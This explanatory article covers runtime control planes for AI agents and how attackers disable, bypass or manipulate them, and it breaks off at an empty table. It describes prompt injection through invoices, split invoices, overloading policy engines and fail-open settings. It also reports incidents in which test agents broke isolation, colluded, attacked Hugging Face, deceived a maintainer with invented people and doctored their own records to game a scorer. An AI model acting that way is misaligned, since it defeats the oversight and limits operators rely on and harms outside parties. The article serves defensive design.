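# Threats to the Runtime Control Planes of AI Agents

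## What is a runtime control plane for AI agents?

The runtime control plane of an AI agent consists of the components that decide whether the agent's actions are allowed, enforce those decisions, record the actions and can stop them while the agent runs. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. For example, an agent with access to a payment system can issue a refund, while a chatbot can only draft a letter about the refund, which a person reads before anything happens. The agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to act on something outside the model, such as sending an email or changing a record. The model names the tool and fills in the parameters, and conventional software carries out the request.

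Suppose a company hands part of its purchasing to an agent. The agent reads invoices and supplier records, sends email, and may pay up to $10,000 per invoice. A finance manager must approve anything larger. With a control plane, the company puts this limit in software that the agent cannot edit and that holds every payment until it has compared the amount with the limit. If the company only wrote the limit into the agent's instructions, it would be relying on the model to follow it.

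### Why the check sits outside the agent

Instructions alone are a poor safeguard because of prompt injection, which is text placed in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Direct injection comes from the person typing to the agent, while indirect injection comes in material the agent reads during a task. For example, a PDF invoice might contain a line about a change of bank account that is hidden from the employee who asked for the payment.

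*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for systems of this kind, concludes that neither the model nor the orchestration layer (the software that feeds the model its context and passes on its tool calls) can serve as a security boundary. A model may produce different outputs from the same input, nobody can reliably infer its intent from outside, and much of its input comes from untrusted sources. Testing therefore cannot establish that it will not act on the next malicious invoice. Tool calls are easier to control because they have a fixed structure that software can check against rules. A payment also has to go through a tool to have any effect, whatever persuaded the model to attempt it. The argument depends heavily on this last point, which holds only if there is no other way to move the money.

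A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can do, and which parts the defender relies on. The trust boundary separates those parts from everything the defender treats as possibly hostile. Errico places the control plane, its rules, its cryptographic keys, and the underlying operating system and network on the trusted side. Security people call this side the trusted computing base, meaning the components that must work correctly for the security claims to hold. The model, the orchestration layer, user prompts, tool outputs, retrieved documents and the agent's memory are all untrusted. Tools and human approvers are partially trusted, because a control plane can restrict how an agent calls a tool but cannot repair a bug inside it, and can send a request to a manager but cannot stop somebody from deceiving her. The purchasing agent's supplier database is hard to place in this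 scheme because it is retrieved data, and therefore untrusted, but the control plane needs some record to compare with the bank account on an invoice.

An agent proposes an action, a tool performs it, and the control plane sits between them. Errico's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (2026) defines the control plane as the layer between an agent and the environments it can affect. This is the shorter text, which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes as version 1.0.

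### The components

AARM is a specification, not a product, with six mandatory requirements and three recommended ones. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), a draft whose peer review closed in July, divides AARM into seven components. Errico reports no tests of a working system, so AARM is better evidence of which parts a control plane needs than of how well they resist attack.

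Action mediation intercepts each tool call at an enforcement point, where the action waits for a decision and the system then carries it out or blocks it. Errico writes an action as a tuple, *a* = (*t*, *op*, *p*, *id*, *ctx*, *ts*), of the tool, the operation, its parameters, the identities behind it, the context so far and the time. A company can place the enforcement point in a network gateway, in the agent's own software, in the operating system's kernel or in the vendor's platform. If the check is unavailable, a fail-open system lets actions through and a fail-closed system blocks them. Errico's requirement on interception forbids a fail-open mode, but the same paper lists fail-open as a configurable setting for the variant inside the agent's software and only recommends against it.

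Context accumulation keeps a running record of the session. After the *n*th action, the context is *C*ₙ = *C*ₙ₋₁ ∪ {*a*ₙ, *o*ₙ, *δ*ₙ}, where *a*ₙ is the action, *o*ₙ is the tool's output and *δ*ₙ is whatever the system derives from them, such as a sensitivity label for the data just read. This record lets the system catch combinations of actions that it would miss by checking each call separately. For example, an agent may have permission to read the customer database and to email a partner, but it should not email the database to the partner. A recommended but optional check measures how far the agent has drifted from its task. The system turns the original request and the current action into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and takes one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Errico leaves each deployer to calibrate a threshold.

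The policy engine compares the proposed action with the rules and returns a decision. Each rule has a condition, a decision and a priority for settling conflicts. The five possible decisions are allow, deny, modify (run the action with changed parameters), step-up (wait for a person's approval) and defer (wait for more information). The engine refuses some actions, such as deleting a production database, whatever the context. In other cases, context can turn a permission into a refusal, as with the emailed customer data, or a refusal into a permission. For example, Errico would let an agent delete records, which the rules deny by default, if the session shows that the user asked it to clean up her test data. Depending on the system's confidence, the engine then allows the deletion or asks a person. This spares users many pointless refusals, but an attacker who can shape the recorded context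 may be able to get a forbidden action allowed.

The approval service handles step-up decisions. It sends the request and its full context to a designated person and blocks the action until that person answers. Errico recommends denying the action if nobody answers in time. The deferral service handles actions that the engine cannot confidently decide on because a rule refers to information the session does not yet contain, two rules of equal priority conflict, or a confidence score is too low. For deferred actions, Errico makes denial on timeout the mandatory default. Errico also caps the number of deferred actions in a session, and the system denies new ones past the cap.

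Receipt generation produces audit records, which AARM calls receipts. Each receipt lists the action, who authorised it, the decision and the outcome. The system signs each one cryptographically so that a later reader can detect alterations. Telemetry export, which AARM recommends but does not require, streams structured events to the company's security monitoring within seconds.

AARM does not specify how closely the component that makes decisions should be tied to the components that enforce them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) separates them sharply. A "reasoning plane" makes each decision using the agent's plan, its session and the source of its authority, and the company's existing network, identity, endpoint and data controls enforce it. Tallam argues that without this plane, the four controls may each approve an action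 on partial information even though the agent's authority does not cover it. That seems right, but it also means that a failure of the reasoning plane affects the whole system, and Tallam excludes a compromise of that plane from the threats the architecture claims to handle.

### Identity, and the means to stop an agent

AARM treats identity as a requirement on the whole system, and none of the seven components is an identity service. Every action must include the identity of the person the agent acts for, the service account it uses, the agent instance, and the session, along with the permissions attached to each. If the control plane cannot verify these, it must deny or flag the action.

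Deciding what an agent may do gets harder when agents pass work to other agents. A delegation chain is the sequence of people and agents through which an acting agent received its authority. Tallam notes that common authorisation systems keep only the last link, and proposes that an agent should have only the permissions shared by everyone in the chain. Suppose a purchasing clerk may approve payments up to $50,000, and the clerk's purchasing agent may pay up to $10,000. If the agent asks a helper that may only read invoices to sort the week's post, the helper still cannot make or approve payments, however broad the clerk's permissions are. Tallam would have the identity system issue short-lived credentials that carry exactly this reduced authority.

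Revocation is the withdrawal of an agent's credentials or permission to act. AARM requires the system to check whether an identity is still valid, which should block a revoked agent's next tool call, but it specifies no component that would let an operator halt an agent mid-task. Tallam's list of interventions comes closer, since it includes pause and rollback as well as narrowing, modifying, deferring and escalating an action.

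*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) described this difficulty for an owner who revokes access to a file while somebody is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting the user off at once may also do damage. For an agent, the difficulty arises when a tool call takes effect outside the system. Before then, Tallam points out, the control plane only has to block the call. Afterwards somebody has to undo it, and a company may be unable to recover money sent to a fraudster's account.

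### One payment, from request to audit record

With the parts in place, an ordinary payment by the purchasing agent might run as follows.

1. A clerk asks the agent to pay this week's invoice from a paper supplier. The control plane stores the request, opens a session and attaches the identities of the clerk, the agent and the service account.
2. The agent calls the invoice tool. The enforcement point holds the call, the policy engine allows it, and the tool returns an invoice for $8,400 with a bank account number. Context accumulation stores that output and labels it confidential.
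3. The agent reads the supplier's record by the same route. The record shows the same bank account.
4. The agent proposes a transfer of $8,400 to that account, with the invoice number as reference. The enforcement point holds the transfer, and no money has moved.
5. The policy engine confirms that the agent's credentials are current, that the amount does not exceed $10,000, that the account matches the supplier's record, that the company has not already paid this invoice, and that the payment fits the clerk's request. It returns "allow".
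6. The enforcement point releases the transfer, using a credential that is good for this payment only. The bank's tool returns a confirmation number.
7. The control plane signs and stores an audit record with the action, the context, the identities, the rule that applied, the decision and the outcome. It sends a copy of the event to security monitoring.

If the invoice had been for $12,400, the fifth step would have ended in a step-up, and the transfer would have waited for the finance manager. If the supplier's record had lacked a bank account, the engine would have deferred.

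Errico separates a tool's output from its effect. In the sixth step, the output is the confirmation number and the effect is the changed bank balance. The distinction matters because a faulty or dishonest tool can produce either one without the other.

### The reference monitor

The US Air Force had a version of this problem in 1972, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer on which some of them could write and run their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the conclusions of an expert panel. Earlier defences had kept outsiders out, but the panel worried that an authorised user might alter the operating system "to by-pass or suspend security controls". A prompt-injected agent is in much the same position, because it has valid credentials but serves someone else's purposes.

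The panel based its answer on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do. Anderson set three requirements for this mechanism.

- The mechanism must be tamper-proof. (Elsewhere the report asks, more modestly, for tamper resistance.) If an attacker can alter the check, its verdicts are worthless.
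- The system must always invoke it. If some programs run without the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

Anderson applied these requirements to a system then in use, Honeywell's GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, including when it handled input and output for a user, so the system did not always invoke the check. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and penetration teams had already broken into it several times.

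The size requirement is the hardest to meet for agents. A rule that caps payments at $10,000 is small and easy to test, but a judgement about whether a payment "fits the clerk's request" may depend on a growing session history and a similarity score from another model, which nobody can test in all cases. AARM specifies both kinds of check. A defender can at least keep them separate, so that the hard limit still holds if the judgement about intent is wrong.

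Anderson also thought that a system on existing machines could be made reasonably safe if it only answered database queries, checked every reference to the data, and gave its users no way to write programs. A purchasing agent with four well-defined tools resembles that query system. If the same agent is given a command line, it resembles the general-purpose machine that the panel could not certify.

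Saltzer and Schroeder turned "always invoked" into the principle of complete mediation, under which the system checks every access to every object for authority. For agents, this means that no action can take effect without passing an enforcement point. Saltzer and Schroeder applied the principle to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. They also required a foolproof way of identifying who made each request, and they were skeptical of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. If the purchasing agent's control plane stores the answer "credentials valid" for fifteen minutes to save time, the agent may keep paying invoices for up to fifteen minutes after an operator revokes it.

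### Disable, bypass and manipulate

Attacks on a control plane fall into three kinds, and Anderson's requirements help to tell them apart, though the fit is not perfect.

Disabling a control plane means stopping it from checking or intervening. An attacker who switches off the policy engine, or cuts the channel that carries an operator's stop order to the agent, violates the requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof. An attacker can also disable the control plane without altering anything, by overloading the policy engine until it stops responding. In a fail-open system, payments then go through unchecked, which also violates the requirement that the mechanism always be invoked. In a fail-closed system, payments stop, which inconveniences the company but sends no money to the attacker.

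Bypassing the control plane means causing a forbidden effect while the control plane runs normally, either because it does not check the action or because it cannot see the combined effect of several actions. In the first case, the purchasing agent still has an old password for the bank's website and pays from there, which violates the requirement that the system always invoke the check. In the second, a supplier splits an $18,000 purchase into two invoices of $9,000, and the agent pays both. The enforcement point holds each payment and the engine examines it, so every tool call is mediated, but nothing checks the purchase as a whole, which is what the limit was for. Anderson's model checks one reference at a time and does not account for such totals. Context accumulation is meant to track them, but a history limited to a single session will miss a second invoice that arrives the following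 week.

Manipulating a control plane means making it reach the wrong decision by changing its rules, its inputs or the judgement of its approvers. Changing the rules, for example by raising the limit to $100,000, is tampering in Anderson's sense. But an attacker can change the inputs without tampering with the engine or bypassing it. If the attacker alters the bank account in the supplier's record, the engine compares the invoice with the record, finds that they match, and allows the payment. This comes closest to violating the requirement of complete analysis and testing, because no analysis of the engine can show that its decisions are right when they depend on records that others can edit or on a manager's judgement. Anderson assumed that the system has positively identified its users and that somebody else protects its terminals and communications. The reference monitor helps a defender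 less against manipulation than against the other two kinds of attack.

### What it does not govern

A control plane governs what an agent does, but does little to ensure that the agent is right. If the purchasing agent misreads $4,800 as $8,400, the amount is still under the limit and the account is still the supplier's, so the payment goes through unless a rule compares the amount with the invoice. Tallam likewise says that the architecture blocks a forbidden action that a model proposes, but that an inaccurate summary is a problem of model quality. Bad advice, a poor choice of supplier, or a rude email also gets through if it breaks no rule.

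Errico's other exclusions include the poisoning of a model's training data, physical attacks, faults inside tools, and the security of the agent's memory store. Two exclusions concern the control plane's own operation. Errico assigns denial of service against the control plane to redundancy and failover, and the deception of its human approvers to staff training, better approval design and the separation of duties. A company can therefore meet every requirement in AARM without addressing either threat.

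## Who might attack it, and what do they want?

For most attackers, defeating the control plane (by disabling, bypassing or manipulating it) is an intermediate goal. A fraudster who raises the purchasing agent's limit to $100,000, for example, has the final goal of getting paid. Most final goals are familiar from ordinary computer crime: money, data, damage to the company, or concealment of something the attacker has already done.

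### When the control plane is in the way

An attacker has to defeat the control plane only if its rules forbid what the attacker wants and there is no easier way to get it. A criminal who steals the finance manager's bank password can take the money without involving the agent. Sometimes the rules allow what the attacker wants. Suppose a genuine supplier bills the company $9,000 for paper it never delivers. The agent pays because no rule requires a delivery note, and the company loses the money even though every component of the control plane worked as designed.

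*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) defines the adversary's goal as getting an unauthorised action to run, such as sending sensitive information to an outside recipient or pushing code before the required checks. By that definition the supplier has not attacked anything, because the rules authorised the payment. The definition suits researchers who want to guarantee that a monitor enforces its rules, but a company that wants to know how it might lose money needs a wider one.

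The final goal also affects which part of the control plane an attacker targets. An agent usually has to read customer records to do its job, so someone who wants the data may only need to get past the check on outgoing messages. Someone covering up an earlier theft needs to change the audit record, not the policy engine. With sabotage, the final and intermediate goals can coincide. An attacker who wants to disrupt the company succeeds as soon as a fail-closed policy engine stops responding.

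AEGIS (2026), a threat model for a governance architecture of the same name, mixes final goals with intermediate ones. It lists data theft and disruption as the outsider's motivation, but unauthorised policy changes as the insider's and privilege escalation (gaining permissions it should not have) as the compromised agent's. People change policies for different reasons, and from the reason a defender can tell which rules need the most protection. An employee who wants to steal will target the payment limit or the supplier records, whereas one who is tired of waiting for approvals may only switch off the approval step.

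### Seven adversaries

The seven profiles below describe positions that an attacker can occupy, and one attacker may move through several of them.

An outsider has no account with the company and no direct access to the agent. They can attack whatever the company exposes to the internet, and according to AEGIS they are likely to exploit interfaces and abuse credentials. If they can reach the policy engine over the network, they can also flood it with requests, which is a good reason to keep it off the public internet. To do anything else, an outsider usually has to move into one of the other attacker positions first.

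The easiest position for an attacker to reach is writing content that the agent reads, since anyone who can send the company an invoice can do so. This attacker controls only the text. They cannot call tools directly, and they often cannot see whether an injected instruction worked. They can act only through the agent's permissions, so the company can limit the damage by keeping those permissions narrow.

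A malicious user can give the agent instructions directly. Tallam counts both a dishonest employee and a stranger with an honest employee's login as malicious users. Unlike the author of an invoice, a user sees the agent's answers and can rephrase a refused request until the agent complies. The danger is greatest when the agent has wider permissions than the user. Tallam connects this to the "confused deputy", a program that a less privileged caller tricks into using its authority for the caller. AEGIS cites a two-week exercise by Shapira and colleagues, in which researchers attacked agents that had email accounts, file systems and command lines, and got agents to accept instructions from other people as if they came from the agents' owners.

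A compromised agent is one that an attacker already steers, through injected text or by other means. It has valid credentials and can try many variations quickly. AEGIS lists "policy probing" among such an agent's capabilities, which means making requests to find out what the rules allow. Palumbo and colleagues also consider an adversary who compromises one agent to make another perform the unauthorised action. For example, an agent that sorts invoices may be unable to pay anyone, but it could write a false summary that leads the purchasing agent to pay.

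A compromised tool acts after the enforcement point has released the call. For example, the control plane may approve a transfer to the right account, but the tool may send the money elsewhere and return a normal confirmation. An attacker who controls the tool can't change the approval decision, but determines what the tool does next and what it reports to the agent and the control plane. A company can detect this by comparing the tool's confirmations with a separate source, such as the bank's statement.

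An insider with access to the rules, the credentials or the approval queue does not need to trick the agent. AEGIS assumes such a person would modify the configuration directly, and its countermeasures include signed policies and a second person's approval for every policy change.

A software supplier provides code that the agent or the control plane runs, such as a library or an update. The supplier may be dishonest, or an attacker may have broken into its systems. Either way, the attacker has access before the company switches anything on, but may know little about the company's rules. AEGIS includes this attacker and gives the motivation as persistence and covert control. None of Tallam's five adversary profiles covers this attacker.

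A single fraud might start with a stranger's invoice, continue when an agent follows text hidden in it, and end with a request to an approver. A defender should therefore ask how an attacker could reach each position and what they could do from it.

### What published threat models trust

Tallam, Palumbo and colleagues, and Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, all treat the agent as untrusted. Palumbo and colleagues treat it as a black box that may attempt any action, and Mohsenzadegan and colleagues treat it as a source of proposals with no authority of its own. The three differ in what they trust and which attacks they leave out.

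| Threat model | What it trusts | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Tallam | The reasoning plane, and signatures whose keys the attacker does not hold | Denial of service, side channels, the model's alignment, and the means by which hardware proves its integrity |
| Mohsenzadegan and colleagues | The governance service, policy repository, identity source, keys and connections to evidence | Compromise of any of these |
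| Palumbo and colleagues | The code that intercepts actions, the tracking of where data came from, the monitor, and the policy itself | Unsafe actions that the policy permits, and policies that let an agent alter the trusted components |

Tallam's architecture is fail-closed, so an attacker who overloads the reasoning plane stops every agent that depends on it. Tallam puts denial of service out of scope, though a saboteur would probably choose it, and notes that rate limits on the network offer partial protection. The exclusion may also matter for theft, because an attacker can block payments and wait for staff to switch the check off, which they will be tempted to do after a day.

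Tallam treats the reasoning plane as trusted, which also limits the insider threats the model covers. The model includes insiders with elevated authority, such as a manager who misuses her right to approve payments, but not an administrator who alters the reasoning plane itself, who could do more harm than the manager.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues built VeriWeave, a system that can allow an action, deny it or send it to a person. It may require evidence, such as an approved change request, before it allows an action. They tested it on 60,000 synthetic cases, some with adversarial evidence, and found none in which it allowed an action it should have stopped. This is encouraging for defence against an agent that submits outdated, unsigned or contradictory documents. But the researchers assumed that the governance service was uncompromised, so the tests provide no evidence about an attacker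 who controls that service or can rewrite its policies. The tests also provide only weak evidence about someone who gets a false but properly signed approval into the ticket system, because that approval might pass all of VeriWeave's checks for authority, freshness, signature and contradictions.

Palumbo and colleagues trust the policy as well as the software. Their monitor, FORGE, uses rules written in Datalog, a logic language for querying facts. In ordinary notation, one of their rules is

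Deny(*a*) ← ExternalSend(*a*) ∧ Tainted(*a*) ∧ HasSecret(*a*).

This rule blocks an action *a* if it sends something to an outside recipient, depends on untrusted input, and carries sensitive data. The "untrusted" and "sensitive" labels spread to anything that depends on labelled material, so FORGE also treats a summary of an untrusted document as untrusted. FORGE is formally guaranteed to enforce the policy it receives, assuming the policy faithfully expresses what the user wants.

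That assumption hides mistakes in the rules. A supplier could get around the $10,000 cap by splitting a larger purchase into two invoices, even if FORGE enforced the cap perfectly. FORGE can also translate rules from ordinary language into Datalog, but if the translation is wrong, the guarantee applies to the wrong rule. Datalog treats a fact as false if it is neither recorded nor derivable, so if a developer forgets to label supplier PDFs as untrusted input, the rule above will not block an email that depends on one. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement depends on accurate facts.

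They also exclude policies that would let an agent change the policy or interfere with the monitor's process. The purchasing agent can easily meet this condition, but a coding agent with command-line access to the monitor's machine may not.

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a policy should name the authorities whose credentials it accepts. The prototype checks whether a credential's issuer is one of the trusted authorities but does not yet verify a cryptographic signature, so it has not been shown to reject forged credentials.

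These assumptions are reasonable starting points for a proof or a benchmark, but somebody still has to deal with the attacks they exclude. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues leave the protection of their trusted components to "conventional platform security", so a company that adopts their design needs to find out who in the company provides that security.

### Agents that no outsider directs

A control plane can also weaken without an attacker. Joshi and colleagues describe "authority creep" in financial firms, where staff gradually relax an agent's confirmation requirements until it has the powers of a high-risk system but only the oversight designed for a cautious pilot. A list of adversaries would omit this risk. An agent that works against its own controls without an outsider's instruction is a harder case for such a list.

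In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents, with no human directing them to, exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure, communicated through an unauthorised message board, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

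Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

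The agents were trying to get a passing score. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the program that scored the tasks, 89 were interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. These categories overlap, and the investigators did not have time to check them carefully. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions than Wijk and colleagues do, but both accounts describe agents trying to cheat on a test.

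The attack did not even help with that, because the agents had already found a way to produce the hidden answers. They believed that OpenAI's scorer would also check how they had obtained them. It did not, so they could have submitted the answers days earlier.

The agents were pursuing the task OpenAI had set, but by means OpenAI had not intended. Their goal was a passing score, which is not one of the usual final goals of an attack. The same thing could happen to a company that tells its purchasing agent to clear every outstanding invoice by Friday. If the finance manager is away until Monday, the agent has a reason to look for a way around her approval, even though nobody has injected anything into its input.

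The incident is weaker evidence about how well a control plane would have worked, because OpenAI had not applied its production safeguards to these tests. OpenAI later found that the system prompt and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both figures are OpenAI's own, and it had improved the monitoring using what it learned from the incident. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the safeguards, which were outside the agreed scope.

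### Broken boundaries and permitted actions

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of incident. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The actions were not independent events, because most were part of one agent's sustained effort. That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

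None of these agents broke out of AISI's test environment. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and nobody had told them not to contact outsiders or deceive people. "Unsanctioned" here means outside what the testers intended, not prohibited by an enforced rule.

The most recent discussion of the two incidents, Bhushan's *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (November 2026), reports no new evidence but usefully distinguishes two kinds of failure. Bhushan calls the OpenAI case a containment failure, in which agents expanded their access by defeating security controls, and the AISI case an authority failure, in which agents used the access they already had to go far beyond their task.

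The two failures call for different countermeasures. OpenAI needed stronger isolation, so that one compromised service would not open a route to the internet. A stronger sandbox alone would not have helped AISI, because the agents reached the outside world through an opening that AISI had made on purpose. AISI needed to narrow that opening and check what passed through it. It now plans to grant internet access only where someone has justified it and to monitor evaluations as they run. In the purchasing company, breaking into the policy engine's server is a containment failure. If an agent stays under $10,000 but pays for things nobody ordered, that is an authority failure, and the remedy is a rule that ties each payment to an order.

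The distinction depends on whose boundary is meant. The AISI agent stayed within AISI's boundary, but it used an anonymity network to get around some of the restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the open-source project. GitHub confirmed that its terms had been violated. Similarly, an agent with open internet access may break another organization's rules while following all the rules of the company that deployed it.

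### The case against inferring hostile intent

The evidence suggests that these agents were pursuing a difficult task and did not stop when the legitimate routes ran out. They do not appear to have been hostile, although a person who did the same things would probably face prosecution. According to a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026). Wijk and colleagues found that many agents wanted to tamper with the records of their own actions. In the cases they saw, the agents' stated reason was always to fool the automated scorer, rather than to hide from people as the tampering might suggest.

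Training is another possible explanation that does not require hostility. The Decoder's coverage of the AISI incident describes "chunky post-training", in which a model learns separate patterns of behaviour for different kinds of task. If its training on security challenges rewarded only completion, the model may pursue a similar test single-mindedly and fail to apply the caution it learned elsewhere. AISI cannot say when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario.

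This does not make the agents blameless. Agents in the OpenAI incident often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some wrote that it might be unethical, but this seldom changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues found no attempts to alert a human. In one exchange that OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after another agent posted a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part. After someone publicly challenged AISI's agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which is harder to explain as an attempt to fool a scorer.

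Impossible tasks also do not explain every case. In several AISI runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope, but in some runs an agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed. The OpenAI investigation could not settle the matter. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that fully investigating such questions could take weeks or months.

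The enforcement point has to block a forbidden payment whether the request resulted from a criminal, a supplier's hidden text or the agent's own persistence. The agent therefore belongs on the list of adversaries because of what it can do, whatever its intentions.

The explanation matters more for deciding where to expect trouble and how to reduce it. If agents attack controls mainly when they are stuck, an agent may look for another route each time the policy engine refuses a request, so a defender should watch what it does next. It also becomes worthwhile to give the agent an acceptable way to fail. OpenAI is now training models to recognise broken or impossible tasks and either ask for clarification or stop. The purchasing company could do something similar with little effort by letting the agent report that an invoice is waiting for the finance manager and counting that as a finished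 task.

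## How might an attacker switch it off or stop it from intervening?

An attacker can disable a control plane by overloading or crashing its checks, changing a setting to turn it off, keeping a stop order from taking effect, or causing so many false alarms that the operators switch it off themselves.

### Overloading or crashing the check

AEGIS describes denial of service using the example of an attacker who floods the decision endpoint, the address to which agents send proposed actions. The attacker can send requests directly or through an agent they already steer, and the flood delays genuine requests or makes them fail. AEGIS counters this with rate limits, backpressure (slowing callers down as the load rises) and queue isolation. Separate queues prevent a compromised invoice-sorting agent, for example, from holding up the purchasing agent.

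Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that checks agents' tool calls against rules, also limits how much work runs at once. *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification from May, sets the default to start slowing requests at eight simultaneous executions and reject new ones at ten. An overload therefore leads to refusals instead of unchecked actions, but an attacker who keeps ten slow requests running can still delay legitimate work.

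A single input may stop the engine from intervening if it takes too long to process. Many rules use regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, and some patterns take exponentially longer on certain inputs. The Microsoft draft warns about accepting patterns from untrusted sources. The text being searched can also come from an untrusted source, because words from a supplier's invoice can end up in a tool call. A defender can test the patterns, cap the length of the text, and set a time limit on each evaluation.

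Agents can also cause an overload without an attacker. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes this risk in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An agent that keeps retrying a failing tool server can bring down other services that depend on that server, and the protocol has no circuit breaker to cut off requests after repeated failures. An agent that keeps resubmitting a refused payment could similarly overload a policy engine, so it makes sense to cap retries there too.

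If the engine runs in the same process as the agent, a compromised agent may be able to crash the engine. The Microsoft draft recommends a separate process for high-security deployments, mainly because the agent could otherwise tamper with the data the engine receives. The separation also protects the engine from the agent's crashes.

### Failing open and failing closed

Crashing the engine helps a fraudster if the system fails open, and mainly a saboteur if it fails closed. Microsoft's *Fail closed on policy evaluation errors* (2026) records an April decision to deny the action whenever evaluation fails, with no setting to reverse this. Otherwise, anyone who could provoke an error, for example with malformed input, could get past all the rules. Failing closed also means that a mistake in a rule blocks legitimate actions until somebody fixes it. Microsoft accepts this because staff notice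 refusals quickly, whereas fail-open errors may go unnoticed. This is a good argument when a faulty rule causes the errors, but during a deliberate attack there may be no faulty rule to fix, and the quickest way to get payments moving again is to turn off the check.

Microsoft's May draft follows the same principle but seems to contradict itself about external policy engines, which the toolkit consults when none of its own rules match. One section requires denial if communication with an external engine fails. Another says that if all the external engines return errors, the toolkit falls back on the default action, which is "allow" unless the company has changed it. The two sections may be meant to distinguish an error that an engine reports from one that nobody handled, but the attacker benefits either way. A company can remove the problem by setting the default to "deny".

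An engine that has crashed or hung cannot return a denial. The enforcement point therefore needs its own time limit and a rule for what to do when no answer arrives. That rule can depend on the action. Under *Fail-closed defaults* from AegisAgent, a small open-source project, the agent-side software refuses high-risk or data-changing actions when it cannot reach the gateway. The purchasing agent could similarly keep reading invoices during an outage while its payments wait. Outgoing email should wait too, because an agent that can read and send can leak what it reads.

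### Why 99.9% availability can mislead

If a company's agents attempt 100,000 actions a day, spread evenly, and the check is available 99.9% of the time, they attempt about 100,000 × 0.001 = 100 actions a day while the check is down. A fail-open system carries out those actions unchecked, and a fail-closed system blocks them.

Most of the 100 actions would be harmless. If one action in 10,000 is forbidden, the agents attempt ten forbidden actions a day, and on average 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 of them coincide with an outage. A fail-open system would therefore let through one unchecked forbidden action every hundred days on average, which a company might well accept.

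But the calculation assumes that outages are unrelated to what the agents are attempting. An attacker who can cause an outage will send the forbidden payment during it, so the chance that the payment goes unchecked is close to 1. The availability figure can stay the same, because 0.1% of a day is 86 seconds, long enough for a transfer. The check that enforces the $10,000 limit is also down, so the possible loss depends on the bank's own limits and the account balance.

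An attacker who cannot cause an outage may be able to wait for one. An agent that retries a refused payment every minute makes 1,440 attempts a day. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of getting through because the check has failed, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁴⁴⁰, or about 76%. If the day's downtime comes in a single 86-second block, at least one attempt is certain to fall within it.

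The timing of an outage matters in a fail-closed system too. Availability of 99.9% allows almost nine hours of downtime a year, and a saboteur would try to make those hours fall on the day the company pays its suppliers. A defender should therefore ask how long the worst outage could last and what agents could do during it. Repeated attempts at the same refused action should trigger an alert, and so should any large payment close to an outage.

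### Settings that turn the check off

Changing a setting is less noticeable than crashing the engine, and a company can do it by accident. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists four configuration problems that may leave agents without effective governance. The security firm Periculo identified all four in an outside analysis of the toolkit. One is a bypass, in which a tool is registered under an unexpected name so that rules based on tool names don't apply to it. The other three, shown in the table, leave the rules absent or without effect.

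| State | Effect | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
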